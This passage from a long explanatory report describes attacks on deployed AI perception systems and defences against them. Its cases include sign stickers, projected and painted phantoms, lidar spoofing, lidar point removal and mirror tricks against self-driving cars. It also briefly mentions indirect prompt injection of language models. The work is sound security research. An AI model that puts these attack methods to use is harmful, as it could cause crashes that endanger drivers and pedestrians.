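# Attacks on deployed AI systems through their surroundings, their data feeds and their outputs

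## Where a deployed AI system can be attacked from outside

A deployed AI system depends on things its owner does not control. A car's camera films whatever is beside the road, and an online model answers almost anyone who sends it a question. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit this dependence and the statistical way these systems work. Some of these attacks require access to the system's code or training process, but many do not. An outsider can change a finished system's inputs to make it do the wrong thing, or examine its outputs to find out which data its developer trained it on.

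A car with driver assistance is a convenient example because it has most of the openings an outsider could use and such cars are now common. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found that at least thirteen sell cars with a windshield camera that recognises traffic signs.

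### From the road to the brakes

The chain begins with the scene, meaning the road and everything else in view of the car. Sensors turn the scene into signals, starting with a camera that collects light. Some cars also have lidar, a laser scanner that sends out infrared pulses and builds a cloud of 3D points from their reflections, and many have radar, which measures distance and speed from reflected radio waves. A satellite-navigation receiver supplies the car's position, and inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation. The software receives all these readings as a data feed, along with anything it fetches from elsewhere, such as a stored map.

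A model, usually a neural network, then converts the feed into a list of objects. For a camera image, each entry has a box around the object, a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Tracking software links the entries from one frame to the next, and prediction software estimates where each object is heading. A planning module uses this information to decide whether to brake, steer or carry on, and controllers then operate the brakes and steering. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a review of 48 studies of attacks on autonomous vehicles, point out that every module in this pipeline relies on the output of the one before it. If the model lists a pedestrian who is not there, the planner handles that entry like any other.

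The scene is the easiest part to interfere with because most of it is public. An attacker can put a sticker on a sign, leave an object at the roadside, or project a phantom, which is an image without depth that the vision system treats as a real object. In all these cases the camera works correctly, but the scene it records is misleading.

Interfering with the sensor signal usually takes more skill, and a driver looking out of the window might see nothing unusual. In this technique, called spoofing, the attacker sends a sensor or receiver a false signal that it processes as genuine. Laser pulses can imitate lidar echoes, and forged satellite signals can shift the position that a receiver calculates. Sound can make the tiny mechanical parts of some inertial sensors vibrate, which the sensors register as movement.

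An attacker can also tamper with the data feed after the measurement, altering readings, positions or stored records on their way to the software without having to deceive a sensor. Systems that take in text have an extra weakness here, because a language model may follow an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document the user only wanted summarised.

An attacker who gets a false value into the chain must still meet several conditions to cause an accident. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a separate review of 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones, presents the chain as a graph. Its nodes are entry points for an attack, errors inside the system, and physical consequences such as a collision. Each link between nodes depends on a condition. For example, a false object in the lidar data becomes a false obstacle only if the lidar reading prevails when the car combines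 its sensors into one estimate, a step called sensor fusion. The error may also have to last for several frames, or appear close to the car, before the planner reacts to it. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization in the review, only 4 were tested on a system that used fusion. A high success rate against one component is therefore weak evidence that an attack would succeed against the whole car.

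### Integrity and confidentiality

All the attacks described so far are attacks on integrity, because they make the system do something its developer did not intend. An attack on confidentiality can leave the system's behaviour unchanged. The attacker sends inputs, records the outputs and uses them to infer something about the model's training data. Often the attacker wants to know whether a given record was in that data. A record that was is called a member, and using the model's behaviour to tell whether a record is a member is called membership inference. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions medical studies of patients with a rare disease, where the fact that someone took part can reveal a diagnosis.

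The leak arises because training adjusts a model to its training records, so it usually fits them somewhat better than new ones. A confidence score can reveal the difference. The stronger tests use a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observed score would be if the record had been in the training data with how probable it would be if it had not. Vassilev and colleagues note that cryptographic protection of the data during training does not prevent this leak, because the finished model still answers queries.

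How much an outsider can learn depends on what the system returns. A car reveals very little each time it brakes or does not brake, and an online model that returns a probability for every label reveals far more. An attacker who wants to make a car brake needs an input that still has an effect after fusion, tracking and planning. An attacker of the online model needs only its output, and can repeat the query as often as the service allows.

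The current edition of the NIST taxonomy, published in March 2025, sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Attackers of predictive systems, which classify or estimate, can aim to disrupt availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy. For generative systems, which produce text or images, NIST adds misuse, where the attacker gets around restrictions on the output. NIST uses "privacy" instead of "confidentiality" because the field has come to use it for both secrets about the model and exposed training data. In these terms, a sticker on a stop sign is an evasion attack, which requires control over the inputs of a deployed model. Membership inference is a privacy attack, which can require only the ability to send queries. The hidden instruction in a document is an indirect prompt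 injection. Poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself, happens mainly at the training stage and is a separate problem.

### What the attacker knows

With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute with them. Few real attackers have this access, but researchers assume it to test a system against the worst case. With black-box access, the attacker sees only what the system does or returns. Many studies assume something in between, called grey-box access, where the attacker may know the model's architecture but not its parameters, for example.

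With black-box access, an attacker may see confidence scores or only a label. Confidence scores let the attacker estimate how the output responds to small changes in the input. With only a label, the search for a misleading input is slower. Even so, recent methods can mislead a classifier with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000 according to Vassilev and colleagues. Sending that many queries to an online service is easy, but with a car, each query may require another drive past the sign.

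Attackers can avoid most of those drives by using transfer attacks. They design the attack with white-box access to a substitute model, then try it on the real target, hoping both models make the same mistakes. This has been most practical with cameras. Khan and colleagues found that black-box attacks were largely confined to camera systems, while attacks on lidar and radar mostly assumed white-box access. Some of the more alarming lidar results may therefore depend on knowledge that a roadside attacker would not have.

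### Adversarial examples and the stop-sign stickers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often only slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. In the usual formulation, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ to an image x that makes the model assign x + δ to a label of the attacker's choice. White-box access, meaning access to the model's internals, makes the search efficient because the attacker can calculate how the output responds to a change in each pixel. The best-known physical case is a stop sign with black and white stickers. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, optimised the sticker pattern over images of the sign under varying conditions, so that a single design would work from many distances and angles. The target classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in 100% of the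 laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. Later accounts often leave out the test conditions. The team had built the classifier itself, had white-box access to it, and cropped the sign out of each image by hand before classification. The camera was a smartphone, and no vehicle acted on the wrong label.

Commercial cars have been harder to attack. Wang and colleagues tried published sign-hiding attacks on four car models, developing the attacks on publicly available substitute models and then transferring them to the cars. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack method, substitute model and car, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

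One likely reason is that once the cars had detected a sign, they kept its type and location in memory until they had passed it. To hide a sign, an attacker therefore has to succeed at every moment when the camera might detect it. If there are ten such moments, independent of one another, and the attack works 90% of the time, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%. Making a car display a sign that does not exist is easier, because one success is enough. Even a 10% chance at each moment gives about a 65% chance over ten. When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, the success rates of some earlier attacks fell from roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

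### Hits and false alarms

Defenders would like a detector that flags fake obstacles, and a privacy auditor would like a test that flags members. The two jobs have little in common except their arithmetic. In both, the test gives each case a score and flags every case above some threshold. Suppose that a detector examines 100 fake obstacles and 1,000 genuine ones, and that its designer tries out two thresholds:

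| | Fake obstacles (100) | Genuine obstacles (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged at the low threshold | 90 | 100 |
| Flagged at the high threshold | 40 | 10 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of fake obstacles that the detector flags, which is 90% at the low threshold and 40% at the high one. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of genuine obstacles that it flags, which is 10% at the low threshold and 1% at the high one. The same table would describe a membership test if its columns were headed "members" and "non-members", but a false positive would have a different consequence. The car's software could dismiss a real pedestrian as a fake, while an auditor would make an unfounded claim that a developer trained on someone's data.

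Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so a single pair of rates describes the test at only one threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every threshold. Random guessing gives a diagonal line, on which the two rates are equal, and a better test gives a curve above it. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve as the chance that a random fake obstacle scores higher than a random genuine one, with ties counting half. Guessing therefore gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the example, connecting the origin, the two measured points and the top right corner with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.92.

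The detector may not be a good one, despite its AUC of 0.92. About 0.86 of that comes from the part of the curve where the FPR is above 10%. At those settings a car would dismiss more than one in ten genuine obstacles as fake, so nobody could sell it. The AUC gives these useless settings the same weight per unit of FPR as the few that matter. The TPR at a low, fixed FPR is more informative, both for a car and for an accusation about training data. At an FPR of 1%, this detector has a TPR of 40%, so it misses 60% of the fakes.

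## Images and objects placed in view of the camera

The stop-sign stickers worked because the researchers had computed a pattern that confused one particular classifier. To make a car react to something that is not there, an attacker may need only an ordinary picture of it, known as a phantom. A phantom pedestrian looks much like a real one on camera, so the detector labels it as a pedestrian. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), which covers a projector attack along with several digital ones, similarly distinguishes phantoms, which exploit the task the model was built to do, from altered pixels, which exploit its weaknesses.

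### Why a detector accepts a flat picture

An object detector learns from camera images in which people have drawn boxes around the cars, pedestrians and signs and labelled them. Training adjusts the network until its boxes and labels match theirs. Its early layers come to respond to edges and patches of colour, and its deeper layers to combinations of these, such as a wheel under a car body. A picture of a car has the same outline, edges and colours as a real car, so the network responds to it in much the same way.

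Ordinary training does not correct this. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (an ADAS is an advanced driver-assistance system), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) trace the problem to detectors that never had to separate real objects from fake ones. If the training images contain no projections labelled as fake, a network that ignores the difference scores just as well as one that notices it. The team also found that Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, marked the people in street advertisements as pedestrians, whereas a human driver sees the edge of the billboard and recognises it as an advertisement.

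### The phantom experiments

Nassi and colleagues tested a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a device that warns the driver but does not control the car. In one experiment, they projected an image of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove the Tesla towards it with the cruise control set to 18 mph. The car showed an obstacle on its dashboard and braked to 14 mph. In another, they inserted a stop sign into a video advertisement for half a second and played the video on a television screen, which stood in for a digital billboard. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, recognised the sign and stopped the car in the middle of the road. The Mobileye device gave false notifications in response to projected and displayed signs.

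The Model X also had a forward-facing radar and ultrasonic sensors, which measure distance with sound, but there was no solid pedestrian for them to detect. Nassi and colleagues believe that Tesla had chosen a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car reacts to an obstacle that only the camera detects. Tesla has not confirmed this, but the policy would make sense. If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as braking for nothing, braking is the better choice whenever the chance that the pedestrian is real exceeds about 1 in 1,000. A confident camera detection could easily exceed that threshold even when the radar detects nothing, because radar misses things too.

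Engineers disagree about how hard this trade-off is to avoid. In Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a repost of a 2020 Wired article, Nassi warns that a car that ignores anything its other sensors don't confirm will probably have accidents. Charlie Miller, then head of autonomous-vehicle security at the robotaxi company Cruise, replies that lidar measures distance directly, so the attacks would not have worked on most truly driverless cars. Miller had an interest in that answer, and the researchers had not tested a car with lidar. His answer is plausible for pedestrians, because a projection on the road adds no person-shaped cluster of points to the lidar data. Lidar is a weaker check on road signs, because only the camera can read them.

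The experiments tested one car model with two older generations of Tesla's computer, HW 2.5 and HW 3, on closed roads, so they leave open how a current car would react. The projections needed darkness, because sunlight washes them out. The team did not break into a real billboard, and it placed its screen in the road instead of beside it. Tesla told the researchers that it could not comment on a car's behaviour after manual changes to its internal configuration. The change here was switching on an experimental stop-sign feature, so the stop-sign result may describe a function that ordinary owners did not yet have. Mobileye saw no flaw, because its system had detected an image of a street sign and the company considered that good enough.

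Informal tests in March 2025 suggest that a result from one Tesla may not hold for another with different hardware and software. The YouTuber Mark Rober drove a Tesla and a lidar-equipped Lexus towards a wall painted to look like the road ahead, so the picture hid a real obstacle instead of creating a false one. The Lexus stopped and the Tesla did not, InsideEVs reported. Kyle Paul, a Tesla owner, repeated the test with a Model Y that had the HW 3 computer. According to InsideEVs, the car failed to detect the wall on every attempt, and Paul had to brake. A Cybertruck with the newer HW 4 recognised the wall every time, according to Supercar Blondie's *Tesla fan recreates YouTuber’s Wile E. Coyote test*. The two vehicles also ran different software, so these few runs cannot show whether the computer or the software made the difference.

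### Drawings that look solid from one viewpoint

Unlike a projected image, paint on the road doesn't need darkness. Street artists have long made anamorphic drawings, which look stretched from most positions but look like a solid object from the right spot. Shuvo and Hossain (2025) used this technique in *PHANTOM* (a different project from that of Nassi and colleagues) to make a flat road marking look like a car to an approaching vehicle's camera. They had no access to the target detectors, so they optimised the drawing on an older detector, YOLOv2, and then tried it on four others, which makes this a transfer attack.

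All the driving took place in CARLA, a driving simulator. Across speeds from 20 to 50 mph, the drawing fooled the detector in every frame by the time the car was 7 metres away. Success was lower over the final approach as a whole, and it varied with the detector:

| Detector | Average success over the final approach |
|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 71% |
| SSD | 54% |
| YOLOv5 | 52% |
| RetinaNet | 27% |

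RetinaNet resisted the attack best, but Shuvo and Hossain attribute this to its lower general accuracy, 65% to 75% compared with 85% to 95% for the other detectors. This fits the explanation above, since a detector that is worse at recognising cars is also worse at recognising pictures of them. They also found a correlation of about 0.97 between YOLOv5's internal responses to a normal car image and to the anamorphic one. Weather and light affected success less than the choice of detector did. Average success was 71% in sunny or cloudy conditions, 63% at night and 56% in rain.

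These percentages are shares of video frames in which the detector reported a car, so they do not measure braking. The short distance also limits how much a car could slow down. At 40 mph, a car that began full braking 8 metres before the drawing would lose only about 9 mph before reaching it, assuming a dry road and no delay. The more likely danger, which Shuvo and Hossain emphasise, is that a driver close behind runs into a car that brakes for no visible reason.

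They also simulated a network in which cars warn one another by radio. A car that mistook the drawing for an obstacle sent out emergency messages, and these extra messages slowed the exchange of safety information. The worst-case age of that information rose from 170 to 287 milliseconds with 60 vehicles, and to 321 milliseconds with 120. The same congestion could delay a genuine warning. But this result depends on the assumption that the first car broadcasts its mistake before any other sensor contradicts it.

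A simulated marking has perfect edges and sits exactly where the designer wants it. On a real road, paint wears and cars drift within their lane, so the simulator can't show how much of the effect would remain.

### GhostBusters: a second opinion from the same camera

Lidar or radar could expose many phantoms, but they add cost, and some manufacturers have been moving towards cars that rely on cameras alone. Nassi and colleagues therefore designed a defence, GhostBusters, that uses only the camera image. After the detector finds a road sign, GhostBusters checks it before the car reacts.

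Four small neural networks each examine one aspect of the sign:

- The light network looks at brightness, since a projected sign usually gives off more light than a painted one.
- The context network sees only the surroundings, with the sign itself masked out, and estimates whether a sign belongs there.
- The surface network looks for textures that a sign should not have, such as bricks or leaves showing through.
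- The depth network uses the shift between successive frames. As the car moves, near objects shift more than distant ones, whereas everything in a flat projection moves together with the wall behind it.

A fifth network, the combiner, makes the decision using the internal activations of the other four, which carry more information than their verdicts would. The work is split because a single network trained on the same task might rely almost entirely on brightness, the easiest clue, and an attacker would then have to fake only that. The depth network could not do the job alone either, because real road signs are also flat. In 90% of the samples, at least one of the four networks disagreed with the others, so the combiner usually has to resolve a disagreement.

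In the team's test, GhostBusters, a committee of networks, caught 99.4% of the phantoms without rejecting any real signs. A single network caught 97.6%, also without rejecting any. Phantoms fooled seven sign detectors between 81.2% and 99.7% of the time without the defence, and less than 1% of the time on average with it. The check took 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card.

A count of zero false positives in n independent images is compatible with a true FPR of up to about 3/n. If the true FPR is f, the chance of seeing no false positives is (1 − f) to the power of n, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. The test set had 5,108 images. Even if all of them had shown real signs, the true rate could still be about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700. At that rate, a car that checked 1,000 signs a day might dismiss a real one about every two days. Many of the images showed phantoms, so n is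 smaller than 5,108 and the true rate could be higher than 0.06%.

The calculation also assumes that the images are independent and that the threshold was fixed in advance, and both assumptions are doubtful. The images came from dashcam video, in which the same sign can appear in many frames, and the team tuned the threshold to make the FPR zero. If they tuned it on the test images, the zero FPR is a result of that tuning and not evidence of how the system would perform on new signs. All the real signs came from night-time drives through city streets, so the test did not cover daylight or country roads. The results suggest that GhostBusters separated these phantoms from these signs very well, but its false-alarm rate on ordinary roads is unknown.

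The phantom images came from projections onto nine surfaces. The published TPR therefore does not cover a stop sign on a digital billboard, the attack that had stopped the Tesla. It also does not cover pedestrians or drawings on the road. The team did test the defence against an attacker who knows about it, using eight white-box attacks on the networks. The committee's accuracy held up better than any single member's, by more than 50% on average. *Adversarial Example Detection Based on Improved GhostBusters* (Kim, Shin and Jo, 2022) later added image frequency, a measure of how finely the detail in a picture varies, as a further clue.

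### Flashing lights that hide a real car

Light can also make a detector stop detecting a real object. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) started from 16 crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. Driver distraction was a primary cause, but it does not explain why the cars failed to brake by themselves. The team filmed a car with emergency lights on its roof, using the cameras of seven commercial driver-assistance systems, and ran four publicly available detectors on the video.

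With the lights off, the detectors' confidence that the image contained a car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, it fluctuated and at times dropped below 0.4. In one pair of frames from a Tesla camera, it fell from 0.98 to 0.03. The bright light scatters inside the lens and changes the colours of the car in the image. A light sensor confirmed that the confidence rose and fell in the same rhythm as the lamps.

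The effect was strongest in the dark. It also varied across the 14 light patterns the team tested. Faster R-CNN performed well with a blue set, but with a red and blue set its confidence was below 0.4 in about 20% of frames. None of the three trackers that Feldman and colleagues tried filled the gaps in detection. Lowering the detection threshold would keep the car in the list of objects but would also add more false detections.

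An attacker could set up such lights on purpose, although the team studied their effect on detectors and did not attack a moving car. The team had no access to Tesla's own detector, so the experiment suggests that the lights may have contributed to the crashes but cannot establish their cause. It also does not explain why the radar did not prevent them. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, told the team it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to emergency lights. Tesla thanked the researchers but said its bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting security flaws, did not cover adversarial changes to the environment.

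Feldman and colleagues proposed a defence called Caracetamol. One network removes the flare from the image, and a copy of the detector, retrained on pictures with artificial emergency lights, examines the result. The original detector still runs on the untouched image, so the system keeps its detections. For the YOLOv3 detector, cleaning and retraining raised the average confidence from 0.50 to 0.71, and the share of detections above 0.5 rose from 51% to 100%. Confidence became steadier, but the share above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%. The SSD detector's average confidence improved only from 0.49 to 0.56. All these figures concern confidence in cars that were present, so they do not measure whether the extra network also causes false detections.

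### Traffic cones in San Francisco and Denver

In July 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel stopped driverless cars in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their hoods. The group held this "Week of Cone" shortly before a hearing on whether Cruise and Waymo could run their robotaxis around the clock, Fortune (2023) reported. Members targeted empty cars, which switched on their flashing lights and stayed where they were until someone removed the cone. By August the group had done this dozens of times, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*. Cruise told Fortune that the protests had little effect on its fleet, and the state regulator let both companies expand their service.

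A cone on the hood exploits how the car responds to a real object, so a better detector or a phantom filter would not help. Neither company explained the behaviour to the US broadcaster NPR, whose report KQED carried. Cuthbertson, in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs*, attributes it to a safety feature that treats the cone as active construction work which the car must not pass. Ziwen Wan, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told NPR that developers make such software very conservative because a safety violation would be so serious, and that a car may then refuse to drive when it safely could. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) supports this with simulations of open-source driving software, in which cardboard boxes beside the lane made a car stop permanently even though they did not block the lane.

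In NIST's terms, coning is an attack on availability. It stops the car from providing a service but does not make it do anything dangerous. A stationary car can still block traffic or an ambulance, and it cannot drive away from someone who wants to damage it. In Denver, where Waymo launched its service in September 2026, police believe one man has thrown eggs at its cars about 30 times, after blocking some of them with his own car and traffic cones. Waymo puts the cleaning costs at $800 to $2,000 per vehicle, and it sought charges in seven cases. The district attorney's office said it did not believe the man had committed a crime, because there was no damage. Officials were still looking into the matter as of December 3, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*.

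## False and missing obstacles in laser and radar sensing

Lidar could expose a projected pedestrian, but it measures distance from echoes, which an attacker can imitate, drown out or redirect. Radar has the same weakness, although it processes its echoes differently.

### How an echo becomes a point

A lidar sensor fires a laser pulse in a known direction and times the echo. The distance to the reflecting object is d = c·Δt/2, where c is the speed of light and Δt is the time between firing and return. Dividing by two accounts for the light travelling out and back. If the echo returns after 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), the light has covered 60 metres, so the object is 30 metres away. The sensor records a point at that distance in the direction of the pulse, and repeating this in thousands of directions produces the point cloud.

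A plain pulse of light carries nothing that identifies its source. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), which describes a chip designed to resist spoofing, points out that a lidar cannot distinguish a real echo from other light that arrives while it is waiting for one. In the example above, if the sensor accepts a false pulse that arrives after 100 nanoseconds, the point appears at 15 metres instead of 30. A diverted echo also produces a false point, because the calculation assumes that the light went straight out and back.

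An attacker can make a car's laser or radar sensors detect an obstacle that isn't there or miss a real one. A cluster of false points in the shape of a car can make the victim's car brake, and the danger then comes mainly from the traffic behind it. If the attacker displaces or erases the points on a real obstacle, the victim's car may drive into it.

### Attacks on older sensors

The first lidar spoofing attack, in 2015, relayed the sensor's own pulses back to it. Relaying takes time, so the false points could never appear closer than the attacker's device. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) credits a later team with controlling the distance, so that false points could appear very close to the victim. This kind of attack relied on the fixed scanning pattern of older sensors, which let an attacker predict the next pulse and time a false echo to arrive at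 any moment, even before the real one.

The number of false points attackers could inject grew from about 10 in 2017 to 200 in 2020. A nearby car produces around 2,000, so attackers still had to exploit detectors that accepted very sparse shapes. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) used better optics and electronics to inject more than 6,000 points into a Velodyne VLP-16, a sensor from 2016, which was enough to draw recognisable cars and people. The points were off by about 10 centimetres within a scan, and the whole shape jumped by about 35 centimetres between scans. Several published defences had assumed that an attacker could not draw a complete car, which was no longer true for this sensor.

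Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023), in *You Can't See Me*, used the same kind of precise timing to remove obstacles. Lidar measurements at very short range are unreliable, so the sensor or the driving software usually discards them. The team sent false echoes that seemed to come from within that range. The false echo was stronger than the real one, so the sensor kept it and the software then discarded it, which made the obstacle disappear without creating a false object elsewhere. In tests against a car moving at 5 km/h, the attack removed 90% of the target's points with a success rate of 92.7%.

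Cao and colleagues also tried the attack on three models that combine camera and lidar data. Even with the camera data, the models' obstacle detection rates fell by between 43% and 76%.

The researchers proposed two ways to detect the attack. A check for false shadows in the point cloud had a true-positive rate of 91.2% and a false-positive rate of 17.5%. If that false-positive rate applies to every scan, a lidar that scans ten times a second would produce nearly two false alarms per second. A check based on the horizontal angles of the points had a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 0.02%. On the same assumption, it would still raise a false alarm about every eight minutes, which is too often for a car to make an emergency stop each time.

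### Random timing and fingerprinted pulses

Newer lidars have two features that make spoofing harder, although manufacturers introduced them to stop neighbouring lidars interfering with one another. Timing randomisation varies the interval between pulses, so an attacker cannot predict when the next pulse will come. Pulse fingerprinting marks the pulses so that the sensor can reject echoes that are not its own. Manufacturers have not published how fingerprinting works, but Sato and colleagues think the sensor sends pulses in pairs and checks the gap between them.

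The researchers tested nine lidars, old and new. Injecting a shape of the attacker's choice worked only on the VLP-16. Nearly all the earlier studies had used that model, so much of the early research on injection measured the weaknesses of a single product. Both new features blocked this kind of injection. It also failed on another older Velodyne model, which fires two lasers at once, so the false points came in pairs at equal distances.

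Random timing does not stop false points from appearing, but it scatters them. The typical error ranged from 1.5 metres to 110 metres, depending on the sensor. Sato and colleagues used these measurements to simulate injection against one detector design, PointPillars, trained on five different datasets. The last column of the table gives the average for five sensors with random timing:

| Training data | Injection success with fixed timing | Injection success with random timing |
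|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |

The team generously counted an injection as successful if the detector reported any object that overlapped the intended position. Even so, results differed strikingly between versions of the same detector design. The versions trained on nuScenes and Lyft could recognise a car from as few as 10 points, which made them hard to blind but easy to fool with scattered points. The Waymo and Apollo versions had the opposite problem. A developer who chooses training data to resist one attack may therefore make the other easier.

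Removal attacks still worked against sensors with random timing because the attacker does not need to predict that timing. Sato and colleagues describe a high-frequency removal attack, in which the attacker sends pulses so rapidly that some arrive whenever the sensor is waiting for an echo. The points on the real object move to random distances, and its shape is lost in the noise. The attack is black-box because it requires no knowledge of the scanning pattern. In an outdoor test, five real cars disappeared from the Apollo detector's output for more than ten seconds.

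The team then simulated a self-driving car approaching a stationary one at 40 km/h. When the attack began with the cars 20 metres apart, the self-driving car crashed in all ten runs with an older lidar and all ten with a newer one that had random timing. It crashed in none of the ten runs with a fingerprinted lidar. Ten runs are too few to establish that fingerprinting makes a car safe, because a car with a true collision rate of 26% would still have a 5% chance of avoiding a collision in ten independent runs.

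Fingerprinting was weaker against injection than against removal. About 100 false points still got through because some pulses matched the fingerprint by chance. When Sato and colleagues simulated a car shape reduced to 100 points, injection succeeded only 3% less often on average than with the full shape. The same 100 points mattered much less for removal, because the rest of the real obstacle stayed in the data.

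A more complex fingerprint would help, but it would need more pulses, and eye safety limits the total laser power. Splitting that power among N pulses leaves each with 1/N of it and reduces the range to roughly 1/√N of the original. Going from one pulse to four would halve the distance at which the lidar could detect an obstacle. Random timing does not reduce the range, so the team recommended it for all future lidars even though it did not prevent the simulated crashes.

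### The moving-vehicle study

Before 2025, physical attacks on lidar had worked only against vehicles that were stationary or moving at 5 km/h or less. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2025) describes a roadside attack on a car approaching at up to 60 km/h. The attack aimed to hide a pedestrian from the lidar on the car's roof and could target the car from 110 metres away.

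At 60 km/h, the high-frequency attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. A car at that speed needs slightly more than 20 metres to stop, even if it brakes immediately, so it would probably hit a pedestrian in its path if it first detected them at that distance.

The team also developed an adaptive version for fingerprinted sensors. It concentrates its pulses on the part of the scan that contains the target, which makes it more likely that some will match the fingerprint. The attacker needs to know roughly when the sensor scans each direction, so this is a grey-box attack. It removed more than 96% of the points in the attacked region on three commercial lidars. It succeeded every time against the moving car, but only until the car was 40 metres away. A car that detected the pedestrian at that point would have a little over a second before it had to brake,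 which is probably enough for an automated system. The result shows that fingerprinting can fail on a car moving at speed, but not that a crash would follow.

The high-speed runs measured what disappeared from the lidar data, not how a self-driving car would respond. A person was driving, and the pedestrian stood beside the lane. The road was private, straight and flat, and the attackers knew the height of the lidar.

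The team ran a closed-loop test, in which a self-driving car's reaction changes what it senses next. A vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, approached an inflatable car at no more than 15 km/h. It stopped safely without the attack but crashed into the inflatable car with it. The vehicle's lidar was an older model without random timing or fingerprinting, and the vehicle detected obstacles from lidar data alone. None of the experiments combined high speed, a self-driving car and a fingerprinted sensor.

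Sato and colleagues say in the slides for their talk that the equipment costs more than $12,000 and that the attack also takes a lot of engineering work. They had informed five lidar suppliers and eight companies developing autonomous cars, and one car manufacturer asked for more time to investigate before publication. Researchers don't know how a Waymo robotaxi would respond, because Waymo uses its own lidars, which they cannot buy.

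More recent work has focused on the sensor itself. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* addresses adaptive attacks, which can defeat fingerprints based on timing alone. Its chip picks new random parameters for every shot, so an attacker who knows the design still cannot predict the next fingerprint. Many lidars reduce each returning signal to one or two distances and discard the rest. The method in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) keeps the full signal and uses a neural network to reconstruct the point cloud, which many researchers had thought impossible under this kind of jamming.

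False points can also affect a robot that works out its position by comparing successive lidar scans. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) used injected points to cause large errors in the position estimate, and describes random timing as a promising defence. This agrees with the tests on the nine lidars, since the attack must place its points precisely, which requires knowing the scanning pattern.

### Phantoms behind a mirror

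Random timing and fingerprinting do not help against a mirror, because the returning light comes from the car's own laser. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used ordinary mirrors to create false obstacles and hide real ones.

To add one, a mirror deflects the pulse onto another object, such as a wall, and the echo returns along the same path. The light covers the distance from lidar to mirror and from mirror to object twice, once in each direction. Halving the total gives

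d(measured) = d(lidar to mirror) + d(mirror to object).

The sensor places the point at this distance in the direction it fired, straight through the mirror. If the mirror is 6 metres away and the wall is 4 metres from the mirror, the phantom appears 10 metres away, 4 metres behind the mirror. A person looking into the mirror would see the wall in the same place but would recognise it as a reflection. To hide an obstacle, an attacker instead angles the mirror so that it sends the pulses towards the sky or the ground.

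Yahia and colleagues tested both attacks on a Kia Soul running Autoware. With a small mirror surface, the detector reported an unknown object behind the mirror. With larger ones, it reported a car, first with 65% and then 74% confidence. They then used the largest surface while the software drove the car towards a turn at 8 km/h. The car stopped whenever the attack produced a phantom in its path. Sometimes it stopped well before the turn, but in other trials the phantom appeared only when the car was a few metres from the mirrors, and the car braked abruptly.

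The removal attack hid a traffic cone from the lidar, and the software marked the area around it as free to drive through. The team did not let the car drive itself towards the hidden cone, so the experiment showed a perception failure but did not test whether the car would hit the cone. The team ran all the trials at low speed in mostly clear, dry weather, and rain on a mirror could change the reflections.

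In a simulator, the team also put a second car behind the victim. In all three mirror arrangements for which they report results, the victim made an emergency stop from just over 25 km/h and the second car ran into it. The second car used a simple rule to keep its distance, so such crashes could be much more or less frequent in real traffic.

A thermal camera exposed both tricks. The phantom gave off no heat, and the mirror that hid the cone showed up as a cool patch on the warm road. But the contrast can disappear in hot weather, and a real obstacle such as a traffic cone may be no warmer than its surroundings. Comparing the lidar data with an ordinary camera image would also reveal a phantom, but a car could not rely on this in the dark, when cameras miss real obstacles. Yahia and colleagues also suggest recognising mirrors from the strength and shape of the echo, but developers would first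 need large datasets that label the material of each surface.

### False objects on radar

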